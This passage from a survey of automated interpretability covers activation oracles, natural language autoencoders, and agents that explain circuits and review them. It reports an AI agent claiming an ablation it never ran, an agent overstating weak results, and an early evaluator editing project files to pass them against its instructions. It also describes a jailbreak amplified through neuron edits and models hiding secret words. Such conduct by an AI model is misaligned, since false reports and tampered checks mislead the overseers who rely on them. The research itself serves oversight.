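On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the program found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. It failed to find one in two others, and the remaining graph had no such feature. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism. It also does not use each feature's layer or position, or the edges between features, so it groups the nodes of a graph but does not trace the path through them.

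The low cost makes it possible to annotate graphs that nobody would otherwise have read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. At 5 cents each, this would have cost about $50, whereas people would have needed at least 1,000 hours to do it. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate the graphs for interest and read the ten it selected. They found two of them interesting, but it isn't known how many interesting graphs GPT-5.4 rejected. In one of the two, the model continued the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

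### Grouping neurons by what they do

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by their causes and effects on the prompts under study. For each neuron, a program uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

contribution to output j = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m

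Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, and yⱼ is the logit of output j. The program then compares two neurons. If a is the cosine similarity of their input lists and b that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is

2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words (a = 0.9) but have quite different effects (b = 0.1). Their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the neurons push the outputs in opposite directions, b is 0 and so is the similarity. A clustering program groups the neurons, but a person has to choose the number of groups.

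Language models then describe what activates each group and how the group affects the output. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had made in the Dallas circuit, using a simulation score like the one for neuron labels. The program scored 0.77 to the expert's 0.78 on inputs, and 0.81 to the expert's 0.65 on outputs. But the program wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one with the highest score, so its lead on outputs is probably exaggerated.

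They also tried the system on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about Llama 3.1 8B's "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take next. The model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of 50 answers. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88 per cent, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent. Both changes also made more answers incoherent, but too few to explain the rise in harmful advice.

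The labels were less reliable than the groups. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" stopped the harmful advice entirely, but the researchers think these neurons help the model follow instructions in general. The label was probably too narrow because every prompt in the data was about medication.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, so researchers need no features or groups. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by training a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, the program adds the activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h, after rescaling v to the same length:

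new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about instructions the other model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, or predicted the words before or after the point where the activation came from. Training took 10 hours of GPU time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours, on a newer type of GPU, for one with 70 billion.

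In one trial, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had a secret word that it could hint at but had learned never to write. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations. When the secret was a coded instruction that a model was following, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier method 52 per cent. The oracle matched or beat the best prompting method on two of three secret-keeping tasks. Later oracles take in more of the model's activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses one that takes in activations from every layer at once.

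The usual objection to such methods is text inversion. Activations contain a lot of information about the words the model is processing, so an oracle could reconstruct those words and answer from them, as anyone with the transcript could. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for open models recovered facts such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy. The oracles therefore read some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong.

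An oracle gives wrong answers as readily as right ones because it has not learned to express doubt. Asking it how sure it is may not help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work in which a language model's written confidence gave almost no information about whether its answer was correct, and reports the same problem in oracles. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is also not reliable evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

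### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that does without them, the natural language autoencoder. It is the tool behind the descriptions about grading in the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, z. The other, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces

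loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers first teach both copies to work with summaries, written by Claude, of the text the model has just read. At that stage the rebuilt activations account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

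The researchers checked other descriptions by editing them. When they gave Opus 4.6 the couplet from the Haiku study, the description at the line break again suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, though some of the new lines made little sense.

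The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as invented quotations from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring positions. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for confirmation elsewhere. They could measure accuracy only for statements about the text, because they could check those against the text itself. Nobody has an independent record of what the model was "thinking", so the error rate for statements about that could be higher or lower.

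A more basic objection is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose the verbalizer's descriptions included the word "Tuesday" whenever the text was about weather. The reconstructor could learn to turn "Tuesday" into a weather activation, and the loss would fall even though the description was false. To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. This counts against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against codes like "Tuesday", which depend on a word's meaning and would survive translation. The team also found that deleting false but relevant statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, so some false details carry information about the activation.

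*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes its title from this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

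Other tests give better evidence that the descriptions contain real information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on three copies of each of four models, with one copy trained to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". Because all three copies received the same prompt, text inversion cannot explain why the descriptions named the right word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a copy's activations and the original model's, and recovered the concealed word for most of their test models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B was usually better at inferring facts about a text, such as the writer's native language, from descriptions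 of its own activations than from the text itself. An investigator still needs another method to tell which sentences in a description are true.

### Agents that explain circuits

A circuit-explaining agent has to choose its own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a system with three stages:

1. A researcher chooses a task and supplies the circuit's components, which a search program or an earlier study has already found.
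2. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 studies each component separately. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments, which can include activation patching, attention patterns and the logit lens.
3. Claude groups the components by their descriptions without running further experiments.

The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects. The agent used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 compared its descriptions with those in the original papers and found that they matched fairly well, but seldom completely. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass, did about as well. The researchers identified several reasons to distrust such comparisons.

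Some of the human explanations were doubtful. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, and the agent disagreed. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that describes such a head accurately loses points because it is scored against the human explanation.

The scores also don't measure how a system reached its answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-tested conclusion. The agent wrote new prompts to test whether its ideas held in other situations, while the one-pass system could not test anything.

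Claude could also give one of the answers from memory. When the researchers asked about the indirect-object circuit without letting Claude run experiments, it listed the heads and their functions. During the trial, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader could easily have missed this prior knowledge. For another circuit, it could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

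To find out whether the systems used the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The systems saw the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled results at α = 1. Accuracy hardly changed until α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply, so the systems were not relying on memory alone. Below 0.7, either memory made up for the noise or the real pattern was still detectable despite it.

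The researchers also proposed a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, and the size of the change can serve as a distance between them. Let a be a head's average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

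With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. Across five circuits, the groups in the original papers had average scores between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups scored below −0.15, and the systems' groups mostly scored near zero. The test covers only the grouping, so a system could group the heads correctly and still describe them wrongly.

Khan and colleagues used the 84 small networks described earlier, whose circuits follow known programs. This avoided the problems of memorised answers and doubtful answer keys. Their agent, HyVE, examines a component, proposes what it does, and writes code to test the idea. If the test fails, HyVE tries another hypothesis. It then assigns the component to one of five categories and describes the whole task. In the network that computes the running share of x's, for example, the right categories are "indicator" for the feed-forward sublayer and "aggregator"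 for the attention head.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores look better than they are. Of the 163 components, 72 belong to one category, so always choosing it would score 44 per cent. The agents also saw examples of each network's inputs and outputs, so they could sometimes work out the task without understanding the circuit. The quality of the component descriptions is therefore the most informative measure, and no model scored above 0.59 on it.

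The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed. They failed more often at testing them, with incomplete plans, code that crashed, or hypotheses they never settled. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model, Claude explained eight of ten components correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right.

### Checking what agents produce

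In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. One agent, for example, claimed to have done an ablation study when its code contained none. Khan's results suggest that running experiments is still a problem too, since nearly half of GPT-5.4's code runs failed, although a crash is much easier to notice than a false claim in a well-written report.

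Tan's group built an agent for this kind of review, MechEvalAgent, which runs a project's code as well as reading the report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe its three tests:

- **Coherence:** the code has to follow the plan, and the results have to support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** the code has to run, and another agent has to get the same results without seeing the original report.
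- **Generalizability:** the findings have to hold for a new model or new data, or the method has to work on a related task.

The trial covered 30 projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure. Some failures were minor, such as code errors that the agent later fixed, but others affected the conclusion. One agent that repeated the indirect-object study wrote that its results "strongly" supported the circuit, although the circuit had kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another measured a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so. Projects by people also had problems, including missing code for published experiments.

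Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. If all 51 were real, the experts missed 37 per cent of the combined 138 failures and MechEvalAgent missed 14 per cent. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than 3.35 hours for projects done by people. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects done by AI agents and about an hour for those done by people. It agreed with the experts more than 80 per cent of the time, but this fell to about 45 per cent on average when it could not run the code or could read only the report.

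This evidence is limited because the three experts co-wrote the paper and only one of them examined each project. MechEvalAgent also ran three times and failed a project on any item that failed in at least one run, which catches more errors but raises more false alarms. If each run independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing a sound item, the chance of at least one of the three failing it would be 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³).

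To estimate how much checking time automated review could save, suppose an agent produces 100 findings a day and each takes two hours to check carefully. Checking them all would take 200 hours, or 25 people working eight-hour days. Suppose also that 20 of the findings are wrong, and that an automated reviewer catches 77 per cent of those (the share of the experts' failures that MechEvalAgent caught) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. People would then have about 23 findings to check, about 15 of them wrong and eight sound.

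| Method | People needed | Wrong findings that get through |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 25 | 0, if they make no mistakes |
| People check ten findings at random | 2.5 | 18 on average |
| A program reviews everything and people check what it flags | About 6 | About 5 |

Random checks measure the agent's reliability with little work. After 20 days, the sample of 200 findings would give the agent's error rate to within about 6 percentage points. But random checks leave most of the errors in place, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular finding still has to check it.

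Automated review removes more errors, but its mistakes may be systematic. If the same language model does the research and the review, it may accept the same bad argument both times, or recall the same published circuit both times and treat the match as confirmation. Bai and colleagues report that early versions of their evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify passing it, although its instructions forbade this. They restricted its access to the files and tracked any changes.

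Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to evaluate an agent like MechEvalAgent. People could partly address this by checking some of the findings it passes. In the example, it passes 77 findings a day, about five of them wrong. Checking ten of the 77 each day would take another 2.5 people and would find about 13 missed errors in 20 working days, enough to estimate roughly how many errors the agent misses.
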